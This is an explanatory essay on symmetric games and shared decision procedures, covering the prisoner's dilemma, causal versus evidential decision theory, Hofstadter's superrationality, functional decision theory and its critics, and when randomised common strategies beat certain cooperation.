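# Do players who share a decision procedure all cooperate in symmetric games?

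## Symmetric games and what it means to share a decision procedure

In game theory, a game consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. The game is symmetric when all players have the same actions and swapping any two players' actions just swaps their payoffs. The best-known symmetric game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. A familiar argument holds that players who face the same situation and decide in the same way will do the same thing, and will therefore cooperate, since joint cooperation beats joint defection. In 1983 Douglas Hofstadter used the name "superrationality" for choosing on the assumption that all equally good reasoners will reach the same choice. Later writers have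 proved theorems based on similar ideas, some of them about program equilibrium, where the players submit programs that can read one another. Whether cooperation follows depends on what "decide in the same way" means, and the phrase has at least four readings.

### Symmetric games

In a two-player game, let u₁(x, y) and u₂(x, y) be the payoffs to the first and second players when the first plays x and the second plays y. The game is symmetric if both players have the same actions and u₁(x, y) = u₂(y, x) for every pair. Matching Pennies is not symmetric in this sense, because one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. In *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also use a looser definition, due to John Nash, that allows relabelling the actions along with the players. Matching Pennies does have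 a symmetry under that definition. The stricter definition suits an argument about cooperation better, because "everyone cooperates" has a clear meaning only if cooperating is the same action for everyone.

With three or more players, a game can be symmetric in more than one sense. Plan (2017), in *Symmetric n-player games*, calls a game totally symmetric if every rearrangement of the players preserves the payoff structure, and weakly symmetric if, for any two players, some payoff-preserving rearrangement puts the first in the second's place. A weakly symmetric game looks the same from every player's position. A totally symmetric game is also anonymous, meaning that a player's payoff depends on how many of the others chose each action, not on which of them did.

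Plan illustrates the difference with a prisoner's dilemma played around a circle. Each player chooses 1 (cooperate) or 0 (defect), loses 1 for cooperating, and gains 2 if the next player along cooperates. The game is weakly symmetric because rotating the players around the circle doesn't change it, but swapping two neighbours does. If there are three players and only the third cooperates, the second gains 2 and the first gains nothing, although both defected. If each player instead gains twice the average of the others' choices, the game is totally symmetric. With two players, the two versions are the same.

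The formal statement of total symmetry is easy to get wrong. Plan points out that a much-repeated formula from a 1986 paper by Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin puts the rearrangement on the wrong side of the equation. With three or more players, the formula implies that all players receive equal payoffs in every outcome, which would rule out any prisoner's dilemma of that size. Fourny (2017), in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games*, writes the formula the same way. The error is harmless in two-player games, such as the prisoner's dilemma he uses as an example.

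### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners invited to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the game with four payoffs: T (temptation) for defecting alone, R (reward) for joint cooperation, P (punishment) for joint defection and S (sucker) for cooperating alone, where T > R > P > S. In the standard game, these are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

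| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

These numbers have a convenient structure. Each player starts from 1, loses 1 by cooperating and gains 2 if the other cooperates. (Plan's two-player game is the same one with 1 taken off every payoff.)

One action strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. Defecting strictly dominates cooperating here, since it yields 3 rather than 2 against a cooperator and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The standard game's only Nash equilibrium is joint defection, which is symmetric. Plan shows that every finite weakly symmetric game has at least one equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy, possibly a randomised one. So even if a theorem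 guarantees symmetric play, the players may all defect.

A player may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. Unless stated otherwise, the players randomise independently. If the row player cooperates with probability p and the column player with probability q, the row player's expected payoff in the standard game is 1 − p + 2q. If both use the same p, this becomes 1 + p, which rises from 1 at joint defection to 2 at joint cooperation.

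The last notion is the security level, the highest payoff a player can guarantee whatever the others do. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Maxmin Strategies*, call it the safety level and compute it by choosing the strategy with the best worst case. In the standard game, the worst case is always that the other player defects. A player who cooperates with probability p then has an expected payoff of 1 − p, which is greatest at p = 0, so the security level is 1. Joint defection gives each player exactly this payoff, while a lone cooperator gets only 0.

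### Causal and evidential decision theory

Dominance seems to be a decisive reason to defect when the other player is not a copy. If a player knows that her opponent is an exact replica, in an identical room, who will choose as she does, the two main theories of rational choice disagree about whether she should defect.

Under causal decision theory, one should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed what one cannot influence. The players have no contact, so neither can affect the other's choice. If the copy cooperates with probability q, then in the standard game cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth 1 + 2q, so defecting is better by 1 whatever q is. A player who follows the theory therefore defects against an exact copy, and the copy defects too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains this verdict by distinguishing efficacious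 acts from merely auspicious ones, such as cooperating here, which is good evidence that one's twin cooperates but does nothing to bring that about.

Under evidential decision theory, a player should choose the act with the highest expected payoff, weighting each payoff by the probability of the other player's action given her own. If the copy is exact, the probability that it cooperates is 1 given that she cooperates and 0 given that she defects. Cooperating is then worth 2 and defecting 1, so by this standard she should cooperate.

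The philosopher David Lewis argued that this disagreement is the same as the older one over Newcomb's problem. In that problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or the closed box and a visible thousand dollars. The closed box holds a million dollars only if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would leave the thousand. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) observed that a replica is a kind of predictor, so each prisoner faces Newcomb's problem with the other prisoner as the predictor. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, notes the objection that this overlooks differences in what the agents are in a position to know. Lewis would defect no matter how alike the two players were or how certain they were of deciding alike, because the partner's choice does not depend on one's own.

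Leslie (1991) argues that if someone is my exact double, I can make certain of what he does by doing it myself. He calls this relation "quasi-causing", and grants that it is not true causation but thinks it just as good for getting things done. The lecture notes *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* raise a different objection to causal decision theory, which is that its defenders have to say a rational agent sometimes picks an act she herself considers less desirable than another she could have picked.

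Causal theorists can concede that, before the predictor makes the prediction, an agent benefits from cultivating a disposition to take only the closed box, while maintaining that taking only that box is irrational. This concession carries over to the prisoner's dilemma only in special cases where acquiring the disposition affects what the copy will do, for instance when the copying takes place after the disposition has formed. Still, it separates two easily confused questions: which act to choose, given that another player resembles me, and which decision procedure to have.

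### Four ways of deciding alike

A decision procedure is a rule that takes a player's information as input and returns an action, or a probability for each action. This definition excludes "Do whatever the other player does" in the standard game, because the players move simultaneously and neither player's information includes the other's action. If both players could adopt that rule, joint cooperation and joint defection would each satisfy it, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the prisoner's dilemma notes, nothing would determine which occurred.

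A decision procedure is common when every player uses it and knows that all the others do too. Without that knowledge, even exact copies can fail to cooperate. Suppose two copies both follow evidential decision theory, but each believes that the other's choice is unrelated to her own. Neither treats her own act as evidence about the other's, so each values cooperating at 2q and defecting at 1 + 2q, and both defect.

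Players decide alike in the simplest sense when they take the same action. If their shared procedure returns "cooperate" on every input, they get 2 each, and if it returns "defect" on every input, they get 1 each. Outcomes where one player receives 0 and the other 3 cannot occur. The familiar argument depends on this reading, which is sometimes a reasonable description. Tewolde and colleagues mention self-driving cars that run the same software as a case where something outside the game forces symmetric play.

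Even there, the players may share only a set of probabilities. Suppose each tosses a separate coin and cooperates with probability one half. They both cooperate a quarter of the time, both defect a quarter of the time, and choose different actions the other half. Each has an expected payoff of 1.5. Tossing one coin for both would give the same average in the standard game, but their actions would always match. In other games, players can do worse without a common coin. Tewolde and colleagues describe a game in which two players earn 12 each if they name the same one of three colours, and nothing if they name different ones. With no way to tell the colours apart, each picks at random and has an expected payoff of 4. A device that chose one colour for both would give them 12 each. A common strategy is a single action or a single set of probabilities that every player follows, and it guarantees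 matching actions only if it involves no randomisation.

Players can also share a policy, a complete plan that says what to do for each input, and still receive different inputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the prisoner's dilemma describes a variant in which each player submits a plan for moving first and a plan for moving second, and a referee then picks the order at random. If both players submit "cooperate if first, defect if second", then under the standard payoffs the first mover gets 0 and the second gets 3, even though their plans are identical. Before the referee picks the order, each player's expected payoff is 1.5. The game's symmetry does not prevent the unequal outcome, because symmetry is a property of the payoffs and does not guarantee that the players receive the same inputs.

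On the weakest reading, the players share a theory of rational choice but differ in their beliefs. Lewis's analysis shows that such players can choose differently. He averages the probabilities an agent assigns to the other player matching her choice, given that she defects and given that she cooperates. Evidential decision theory favours cooperating when this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the gain from one's own defection divided by the gain from the other's cooperation. In the standard game r is 1/2, so the threshold is 3/4. If one evidential reasoner puts the chance of a match at 0.9 whichever choice she makes, cooperating is worth 1.8 to her and defecting 1.2, so she cooperates. If the other puts it at 0.6, the figures are reversed and he defects. Two causal reasoners with these beliefs would both defect, because causal decision theory recommends defecting in this game whatever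 a player believes.

One could legitimately count beliefs as part of the input and say that all evidential reasoners share a single procedure, but sharing a procedure would then imply very little about what anyone does.

### Three separate claims

The argument that symmetric players will cooperate runs together three claims, and a theorem may support one of them while leaving the others open.

The first claim is that players who share a decision procedure act alike. This follows if the procedure does not randomise and all the players receive the same input. Otherwise it needs a separate argument. The coin-tossers and the players in the referee's game are counterexamples to the general claim.

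Players who act alike do not necessarily cooperate. In the standard game, acting alike leaves two possible outcomes, joint cooperation and joint defection, and does not determine which one occurs. Two copies who follow causal decision theory, for example, act alike and both defect. To conclude that the players cooperate, one must also assume that they choose by comparing the two joint outcomes. Causal and evidential theorists disagree about whether players should choose this way.

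The third is that if they cooperate, no one does better than another. If "they" means everyone, even the weak form of symmetry is enough to prove this. For any two players, some payoff-preserving rearrangement puts one in the other's place. When everyone cooperates, that rearrangement leaves the actions unchanged, so the two players' payoffs are equal. The proof fails when some players cooperate and others defect. In the standard game, a lone cooperator gets 0 while the defector gets 3. Whether the players do equally well then depends on whether one compares these payoffs or the 1.5 that each player in the referee's game could expect before the draw.

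## The argument that players who reason alike will all cooperate

The best-known version of the argument comes from Hofstadter's magazine column of June 1983, reprinted with a postscript in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985). He had written to twenty friends, asking each to reply with a single letter, C to cooperate or D to defect. The letter would count as that friend's move in a separate prisoner's dilemma against each of the other nineteen. The payoffs in each pairing were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, in dollars, so everyone would get $57 if all twenty cooperated and $19 if all defected. Hofstadter told the friends not to consult one another and to aim for as much money as possible for themselves, rather than to beat the others or raise the total.

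Defecting is the dominant action here too. If k of the other nineteen players cooperate, a player gets 3k dollars by cooperating and 5k + (19 − k) = 4k + 19 dollars by defecting. Defecting therefore pays k + 19 dollars more, which is $19 if nobody else cooperates and $38 if everybody else does. Hofstadter thought that rational players should cooperate anyway, but fourteen of his friends defected.

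### The steps of the argument

His reasoning can be set out as follows.

1. All the players face the same situation.
2. Reasoning alone settles what to do in it, and settles on one answer.
3. Every player is able to find that answer.
4. Every player knows that the others can find it, knows that they know this, and so on.
5. So either all the players cooperate or all of them defect.
6. Each player gets $57 if all cooperate and $19 if all defect.
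7. So each player should cooperate.

The argument starts from the symmetry of the game. Everyone received the same letter and faced the same payoffs, and Hofstadter tried to word the letter so that everyone would picture the situation the same way.

Hofstadter supported the claim that reasoning yields one answer by comparing it to arithmetic. Two schoolchildren in different counties who divide 507 by 13 both get 39 without communicating. He held that a valid argument must compel everyone who follows it, since otherwise its conclusion would be a matter of preference. This is a strong assumption. Bob Wolf, a mathematician who specialised in logic, told him that the game was a paradox with no rational solution, and that he would therefore defect. Hofstadter objected that Wolf couldn't deny that there was a rational answer and then claim to have deduced one. That is a fair objection to Wolf's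 reason for defecting, but if Wolf was right that reason gives no answer, Hofstadter's own argument fails at its second step.

Hofstadter called players who meet the requirement about what they know of one another superrational. They are rational, rely on one another to be rational, rely on one another to rely on this, and so on without end. He used a game that Wolf had invented to show what can go wrong otherwise. Twenty people each have a button. Pushing it pays $100 for certain. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Hofstadter feared that a player who wavered slightly would infer that the others were wavering too, which would give her more reason to push, until everyone pushed. He called this "reverberant doubt". A player can have some doubt, however, and still get a higher expected payoff by refraining. The chance that all nineteen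 others refrain only has to be above one in ten, and it is if each of them, independently, is less than about 11 per cent likely to push. If each is 1 per cent likely to push, the chance that all of them refrain is 83 per cent.

Confidence in the others is enough to solve Wolf's game but not the prisoner's dilemma. In Wolf's game, a player who is sure that the others will refrain gets $1,000 by refraining and $100 by pushing. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who is sure that her nineteen partners will cooperate gets $57 by cooperating and $95 by defecting. So even unlimited mutual knowledge of rationality supports the argument only up to its fifth step, that everyone will act alike.

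### The missing premise

Twenty causal decision theorists could accept the first six steps and still defect, just as two copies who follow that theory do. They would agree that defecting is the game's one correct answer, and each would find it and know that the others had too. They would also agree that either everyone will cooperate or everyone will defect, and that everyone would be better off if they all cooperated. Sharing a decision procedure therefore does not guarantee that all players will cooperate.

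The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts this result as correct. In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), he discusses a version in which a prisoner called Twinky and her clone each get five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. He holds that two rational prisoners will both confess and serve five years each, although they would have served one year each had they been irrational.

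Hofstadter came close to conceding the point when he discussed his friend Scott Buresh, who assumed that everyone had reasoned as he had. Buresh noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, inferred that six or seven of the twenty players would do so, worked out what he would earn against them, and defected. Hofstadter replied that this calculation would have favoured defecting however many cooperators Buresh had assumed, and that anyone who regards their decision as independent of the others' should indeed defect. Buresh had used his resemblance to the others to predict their choices, but his prediction did not take his own final choice into account.

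The missing premise is therefore about how a player values her actions. Suppose a player in the standard game thinks the other will cooperate with probability q_C supposing she cooperates, and with probability q_D supposing she defects. Her expected payoff is then 2q_C from cooperating and 1 + 2q_D from defecting, so she should cooperate only if q_C − q_D is greater than 1/2. A causal decision theorist sets the two probabilities equal, so the difference is zero. Hofstadter's argument requires q_C = 1 and q_D = 0. Players who share a procedure may both set the probabilities in either of these ways. They will cooperate only if the procedure treats the other player's matching choice as a consequence of one's own, or treats one's own choice as evidence for it.

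The comparison with arithmetic doesn't supply this premise. The schoolgirl writes 39 because it is correct, not because she would prefer everyone to write 39. If the game has one rational answer in the same way, then only one of the two uniform outcomes was ever possible, and someone who accepts the dominance argument will say that it is joint defection. Preferring $57 to $19 would then be no reason to think that C is correct. Hofstadter needs the correct answer to depend on which uniform outcome is better. That may be a defensible view of rational choice, but it goes well beyond the claim that rational people agree.

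He also offered an analogy about two concerts on the same evening. You and your friend Jane have almost identical tastes. You can't bear to miss Concert A, and you would love to hear Jane's report of Concert B. But the more closely her taste matches yours, the more certain she is to go to Concert A too. Likewise, a player who defects in the hope of collecting $5 from each cooperator can't expect any cooperators if the others think as she does. This is a good argument against defecting in the hope that others will cooperate, but it doesn't refute the dominance argument, because a player surrounded by defectors still gets $19 by defecting and nothing by cooperating.

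### Formal versions

Hofstadter never published a full theory of superrationality. He conveyed the idea through the prisoner's dilemma and other examples, according to the entry on superrationality at LessWrong, an online forum. The entry's reading of these examples is that in symmetric games, one should reason as if one controlled the other player's policy. Later writers have supplied definitions, all of which pick the best of the outcomes in which every player takes the same action. In a two-player game, these outcomes lie on the diagonal of the payoff table.

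Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018), in *Superrational types*, call an action a* superrationally justifiable if no player would get more from everyone's playing some other action:

uᵢ(a*, …, a*) ≥ uᵢ(a, …, a) for every player i and every action a.

A superrational profile is an outcome in which everyone plays the same superrationally justifiable action. In a symmetric game, all players get the same payoff whenever they all act alike, as they do when everyone cooperates. They therefore rank these uniform outcomes identically. If the game has finitely many actions, at least one uniform outcome gives the highest payoff, so the game has at least one superrational profile. The result also holds when the players can share a randomised strategy, though the proof then needs the continuity of expected payoffs.

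A superrational profile can exist without being cooperative or giving the players a good payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, the superrational profile is joint cooperation only because its payoff, R, is greater than the payoff for joint defection, P. Tohmé and Viglizzo also give a game in which two players get 1 each if they choose different actions and nothing if they choose the same one. Both outcomes in which the players match are superrational profiles, and the players get nothing in either, while they get 1 each in the Nash equilibria in which they differ.

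Fourny uses the name "Hofstadter equilibrium" for the best uniform outcome of a symmetric game. It need not be an equilibrium in Nash's sense, since in the standard game either player could gain 1 by leaving joint cooperation. He proves that a Hofstadter equilibrium always gives each player at least her security level. If σ is the action played in it, then for any other action v,

u(σ, …, σ) ≥ u(v, …, v) ≥ the worst payoff that v can give.

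This holds for every v, so it holds for the action with the best worst case. In the standard game, joint cooperation pays 2 and the best worst case is 1. But joint defection passes the same test because it pays exactly 1, so the theorem doesn't single out cooperation.

The proof also depends on treating randomisation consistently. Fourny considers only unrandomised actions. In the game that rewards players for differing, the best uniform outcome without randomising gives each player 0, but a player who tosses a fair coin can expect 1/2 whatever the other does. If security levels allow for coin tosses, the common strategy must allow for them too. Both players then toss a coin, and each expects 1/2.

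His other theorem uses a test that Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass devised for players who think that the others' choices might vary with their own. The test eliminates an action only if its best payoff is below the worst payoff of some other action, and then repeats the comparison with the actions that are left. Fourny shows that the action played in a Hofstadter equilibrium always survives. Defecting also survives in the standard game, because its best payoff is 3 and the worst payoff from cooperating is 0.

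The economist John Roemer defines a simple Kantian equilibrium as the strategy that each player would most like all the players to play. In a symmetric game where players don't randomise, this is the same action that Fourny and Tohmé and Viglizzo pick out. The name suggests a moral rule, and a player could follow it without believing that the others' choices are tied to hers. The writer Martin Gardner, one of Hofstadter's friends, separated the two ideas, saying that he would cooperate on Kantian grounds if he wanted to maximise his satisfaction, but would defect to maximise his money.

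None of these definitions involves a decision procedure. The players act alike because the definitions cover only outcomes in which they do, so the theorems are about what would be best if everyone had to act alike. They don't establish whether players who share a decision procedure have to act alike.

Tohmé and Viglizzo try to answer it by modelling what the players believe. Each player has a type, which specifies her beliefs about the other players' actions and types. A player has a superrational type if she is certain that all the others share her type and that they will all play the same superrationally justifiable action. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a player is certain that the other player shares her type and will cooperate.

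Tohmé and Viglizzo point out that she may still defect. She expects 3 from defecting and 2 from cooperating, so she defects if she maximises her payoff given her beliefs. When two such players meet, both defect, and each is wrong about the other. Tohmé and Viglizzo rule this out by adding the condition that a player of superrational type does whatever she expects the others to do. They then prove that everyone plays the superrationally justifiable action, if there is only one such action. The proof takes one line because the beliefs and the added condition already contain the conclusion.

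The proviso is needed because shared standards don't always single out one action. Suppose two players get 3 each if both choose a or both choose b, 2 each if both choose c, and nothing otherwise. One may be certain that they will both play a, and the other that they will both play b. Each then plays the action she expects her partner to play, so both get nothing.

Another of their examples shows how little sameness contributes by itself. Two players in a prisoner's dilemma have matching types, and each is certain that the other will defect. If each does what she expects of the other, both defect, and neither is mistaken about anything. They are as alike as two cooperators would be. The requirement that the expected action be superrationally justifiable rules out this case, and that requirement concerns payoffs rather than resemblance.

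Tohmé and Viglizzo compare their conditions with those that Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger gave for Nash equilibrium. In the simplest case, Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions also consist of beliefs about what the others will do and a rule for acting on those beliefs. Their rule is to choose one's best response, which leads to joint defection in the prisoner's dilemma. The two approaches therefore differ in how players respond to the others, which causal and evidential decision theorists already disagreed about.

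### The charge of magical thinking

The usual objection to Hofstadter's argument is that it treats causally independent choices as if one could control the others. Sidney Nagel, another of the twenty friends, wanted to cooperate but couldn't justify it. He reasoned that his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's, so he might as well treat the others' choices as fixed, and then his best option was to defect. Hofstadter knew that "If I choose C, then everyone will choose C" sounded like a belief in voodoo. His letter even invited the players to imagine that the others had sent in their answers a week earlier.

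Hofstadter replied that his argument involves no unusual causes. Two counties on opposite sides of the country may vote alike in election after election because their voters are alike, without either county influencing the other. He suggested a more careful wording: if reasoning leads me to C, it will lead everyone to C, since I reason the same way as the others. To explain how this could apply to answers already in their envelopes, he returned to the division problem. Someone first writes 49, then checks her work and changes her answer to 39. She now expects the other envelopes to contain 39 as well, but she doesn't think the numbers inside have just changed.

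This refutes the charge of believing in voodoo, but it also concedes the causal decision theorist's point. If cooperating changes only what a player believes is in the envelopes, then the number of Cs in them is the same whatever she does, and she earns at least $19 more by defecting.

An evidential decision theorist can grant all of this. In her view, q_C and q_D are ordinary conditional probabilities, like those television networks use to forecast an election from a few early returns. She can conclude that the other players have probably done as she does without having any influence on them. The two sides can agree about every causal fact and still disagree about whether such evidence is a reason to act.

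The evidential reply has a technical difficulty if the players are assumed to be ideally rational. A player who has finished reasoning and is certain that she will cooperate gives defecting a probability of zero. On the usual definition, calculating q_D then requires dividing by zero, so she has nothing to compare cooperating with. Schwarz notes that many writers, from Kolmogorov onwards, have denied that such quantities must be undefined. The problem doesn't arise for a player who is still undecided.

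A different reply gives up the assumption that whatever I can't cause would have been the same if I had acted differently. In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, Fourny (2017) asks what would happen if I chose otherwise, as the causal theorist does, but answers that if I had defected, the other player would have defected too, although I wouldn't have caused her to. He takes the distinction between causal and counterfactual independence from the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy and illustrates it with entangled particles. If the measurement of one particle had come out differently, the measurement of the other would have too, even though no signal can pass between them.

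Schwarz says of Newcomb's problem that if a box is empty, then on the natural reading, someone who took only that box would get an empty box, however good the predictor. By the same standard, if the other player's sealed envelope holds a D, it would still have held a D if I had cooperated. Schwarz also allows a second reading, on which we reason backwards from the act to whatever must have led to it, and he thinks this reading becomes available when the predictor is highly reliable. The case for it is about as strong as it could be when the other player is my exact copy. But that doesn't show we should use this reading to decide what to do.

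### Functional decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares built functional decision theory on the idea that two players who run the same procedure are not really making separate decisions. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky had the same basic intuition as Hofstadter but tried to reclaim the word "rational" instead of adopting a new word. As Schwarz describes it, an agent who follows the theory asks what would happen if the theory recommended a given act for the problem in front of her, rather than what would happen if she performed that act.

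Suppose that Twinky and her clone both follow the theory. If it recommended silence, both would stay silent and serve one year. If it recommended confessing, both would confess and serve five years. Because one year is better than five, the theory recommends silence, and both stay silent. Neither influences the other, just as two pocket calculators that display the same sum don't influence each other. The theory therefore includes the premise missing from Hofstadter's argument. Whenever the other player applies the same theory to the same problem, q_C is 1 and q_D is 0.

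Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. He thought it made a significant point and recommended major revisions, but he also thinks the theory is wrong. His most technical objection is that the agent has to suppose something mathematically false. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the theory as a mathematical function, which has a fixed output for each input. If the output for the twins' problem is in fact "stay silent", then it is mathematically false that the output is "confess". In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood. It would then be just as true that the clone would stay silent if the function returned "confess", and the agent would have no basis for comparing one year with five. Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to work out probabilities under such a supposition, and they present this as the main open question for their theory.

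Hofstadter's argument has the same difficulty if exactly one answer is correct, because it compares "all C" with "all D" when correct reasoning leads to one and rules out the other. Schwarz wonders why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a given act, which is at least possible. For exact copies this seems to be enough, since Twinky and her clone are the same kind of agent.

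Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that agents who follow their theory do better than those who follow causal decision theory. Schwarz replies that this depends on what is compared. Twins who both stay silent each serve four years less than twins who both confess. But whatever her clone does, Twinky serves less time if she confesses, one year less if the clone stays silent and five years less if the clone confesses. Schwarz grants that purely selfish agents in a world like ours might do better over a lifetime if they followed functional decision theory, but he doesn't think this makes its recommendations rational. The disagreement is partly the earlier one between choosing an act and choosing a decision procedure.

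His case called Procreation targets the part of functional decision theory that produces cooperation. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist in misery than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed the theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably never have been born. So the theory recommends that he have children, although he already exists and nothing he does now can change that. Twinky stays silent because, when she supposes that the theory recommends an option, she supposes it for everyone who follows the theory, including her clone. The supposition covers the father in Procreation for the same reason. Anyone who accepts the verdict for Twinky on these grounds must also accept the verdict in Procreation, or explain why the supposition should extend to a clone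 but not to a parent.

Schwarz calls the theory's recommendations insane, but he doesn't claim to have refuted them, since neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts. He thinks a better way to design agents who cooperate is to change what they care about. If Twinky cares about her clone's years in prison as much as her own, he says, staying silent becomes the dominant choice. With his numbers it is only weakly dominant, because silence reduces the total from ten years to two if the clone is silent but leaves it at ten if the clone confesses. In the standard game, cooperating is strictly dominant for such players, because it raises the sum of the payoffs from 3 to 4 against a cooperator and from 2 to 3 against a defector. They would cooperate with strangers as readily as with copies, even if they were causal decision theorists. They would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma,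 though, because the payoffs in a game are meant to reflect everything the players care about.

### Games without symmetry

Picking the best uniform outcome makes sense only if the players agree on which one is best. Tohmé and Viglizzo illustrate this with the Battle of the Sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but one prefers boxing and the other ballet. If they go to the same event, the one who prefers it gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they go to different events, both get nothing. No uniform outcome is best for both, so the game has no superrational profile.

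In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, Fourny reaches joint cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma without appealing to symmetry. He assumes that the players are rational and know one another's choices, and that both things would still have been true if someone had chosen differently. In the standard game, nobody would knowingly accept 0 when defecting guarantees 1, which eliminates the two outcomes with a lone cooperator. Cooperating then guarantees 2, which eliminates joint defection. The method extends to asymmetric games, as long as no player is indifferent between two outcomes. At most one outcome survives, and no other outcome is better for everyone. But no outcome survives in the Battle of the Sexes or in chicken, a symmetric game in which two drivers head towards each other and choose whether to swerve. They get 2 each if both swerve and nothing if neither does. If only one swerves,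 that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. Swerving guarantees at least 1, which eliminates the crash. Going straight then guarantees 3, but no remaining outcome gives both drivers that much. Players who followed Hofstadter's argument would still both swerve, because that is the best uniform outcome.

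## When the best common strategy is not cooperation by everyone

Hofstadter argues that each player should pick the best of the outcomes in which everyone acts alike. With two actions there are only two such outcomes, and in the prisoner's dilemma joint cooperation is the better one. If the players can randomise, though, they can share any probability of cooperating between 0 and 1. For some payoffs, every player does better on average if they all cooperate with some probability below 1 than if they all cooperate every time. In those games, players who accept all of Hofstadter's argument, including the premise that causal decision theorists reject, will sometimes defect.

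### When certain cooperation is best

Suppose two players independently cooperate with the same probability p. They both cooperate with probability p², both defect with probability (1 − p)², and choose different actions with probability 2p(1 − p). When their actions differ, each is equally likely to be the one who gets T and the one who gets S. The expected payoff to each player is therefore

V(p) = p²R + p(1 − p)(S + T) + (1 − p)²P.

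At p = 1 this equals R. Subtracting V(p) from R and factorising gives

R − V(p) = (1 − p)[p(2R − S − T) + (1 − p)(R − P)].

If 2R ≥ S + T, the square bracket is positive for every p below 1, because R is greater than P, so cooperating for certain beats every other common probability. If 2R < S + T, the bracket is negative when p is close enough to 1, so players who all cooperate with a probability slightly below 1 get more than R on average. Cooperating for certain is therefore the best common strategy exactly when two cooperators together get at least as much as a cooperator and a defector.

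To find the best p when this condition fails, rewrite the payoff as

V(p) = P + (S + T − 2P)p − (S + T − R − P)p².

S + T is now greater than 2R, and so greater than R + P. The graph of V is therefore a hill, with its peak at

p* = (S + T − 2P) / (2(S + T − R − P)).

The peak, p*, always lies between 1/2 and 1. As the temptation T grows, p* falls towards 1/2, where the players are most likely to choose different actions, but never reaches it.

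The standard game satisfies the condition, because 2R is 4 and S + T is 3. The high-temptation game, with T = 6, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, does not, because S + T is 6. If both players cooperate with probability p, each expects V(p) = 1 + 4p − 3p². This is greatest at p = 2/3, where each expects 7/3, compared with 2 from joint cooperation. Both players then cooperate 4/9 of the time, exactly one cooperates 4/9 of the time, and both defect the remaining 1/9. Any common probability strictly between 1/3 and 1 also gives each player more than 2.

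These are averages, and in any one play a player has a 1/3 chance of getting less than 2, including a 2/9 chance of getting nothing. If the payoffs are sums of money, a cautious player might reasonably prefer a sure 2. If the payoffs are utilities in the usual sense, they already reflect her attitude to risk, and she should prefer the gamble.

Hofstadter did the same calculation for his own payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, where V(p) = 1 + 3p − p². This rises all the way from p = 0 to p = 1, so randomising doesn't help. In the twenty-player game the expected payoff is 19 times as large, because each player faces nineteen pairings, though Hofstadter thought that the computation became more complex with more players. His friend Chris Morgan tossed a coin over the phone and cooperated. If all twenty had tossed coins, each would have expected $42.75, rather than the $57 from certain cooperation. Hofstadter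 also asked his friends about a version with a stronger temptation to defect, and left readers to work out whether rolling a die would help there.

### Roemer's version

Roemer (2015), in *How we cooperate … perhaps*, obtained the same result for simple Kantian equilibrium. He rescaled the payoffs so that R = 0, T = 1, S = −c and P = −b, with b smaller than c. The players then cooperate for certain if c is at least 1, and otherwise with probability (2b + 1 − c) / (2(1 + b − c)). Since 2R is 0 and S + T is 1 − c, the condition c ≥ 1 is equivalent to 2R ≥ S + T. On his scale the high-temptation game has c = 1/2 and b = 1/4, and his formula also gives 2/3. Roemer conceded that cooperation in his sense doesn't always produce what we might intuitively regard as ideal cooperative behaviour.

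His result for chicken has the same form, because the derivation requires only that R be greater than P. In the earlier example, 2R and S + T are both 4, so both drivers should always swerve. If the driver who goes straight alone gets 4 instead of 3, the best common probability of swerving falls to 5/6. Each driver's expected payoff is then slightly more than 2, and they crash once in 36 meetings on average.

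Curry and Roemer (2012), in *Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization*, dropped the assumption that both players use the same probability of cooperating. They called a pair of probabilities a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium if neither player would prefer to multiply both by the same factor. They proved that in the prisoner's dilemma, the only such equilibrium apart from joint defection has both players using the best common probability. Joint defection qualifies trivially, because both probabilities are zero and multiplying them changes nothing.

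*Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) examines what follows from this peculiarity of zero in a two-player game where each player's contribution benefits both. Suppose each unit contributed is worth 1 to each player, and contributing x units costs the contributor x²/2. A player who treats the other's contribution as fixed contributes 1 unit, and two such players get 1.5 each. The best common contribution is 2 units, which gives them 2 each.

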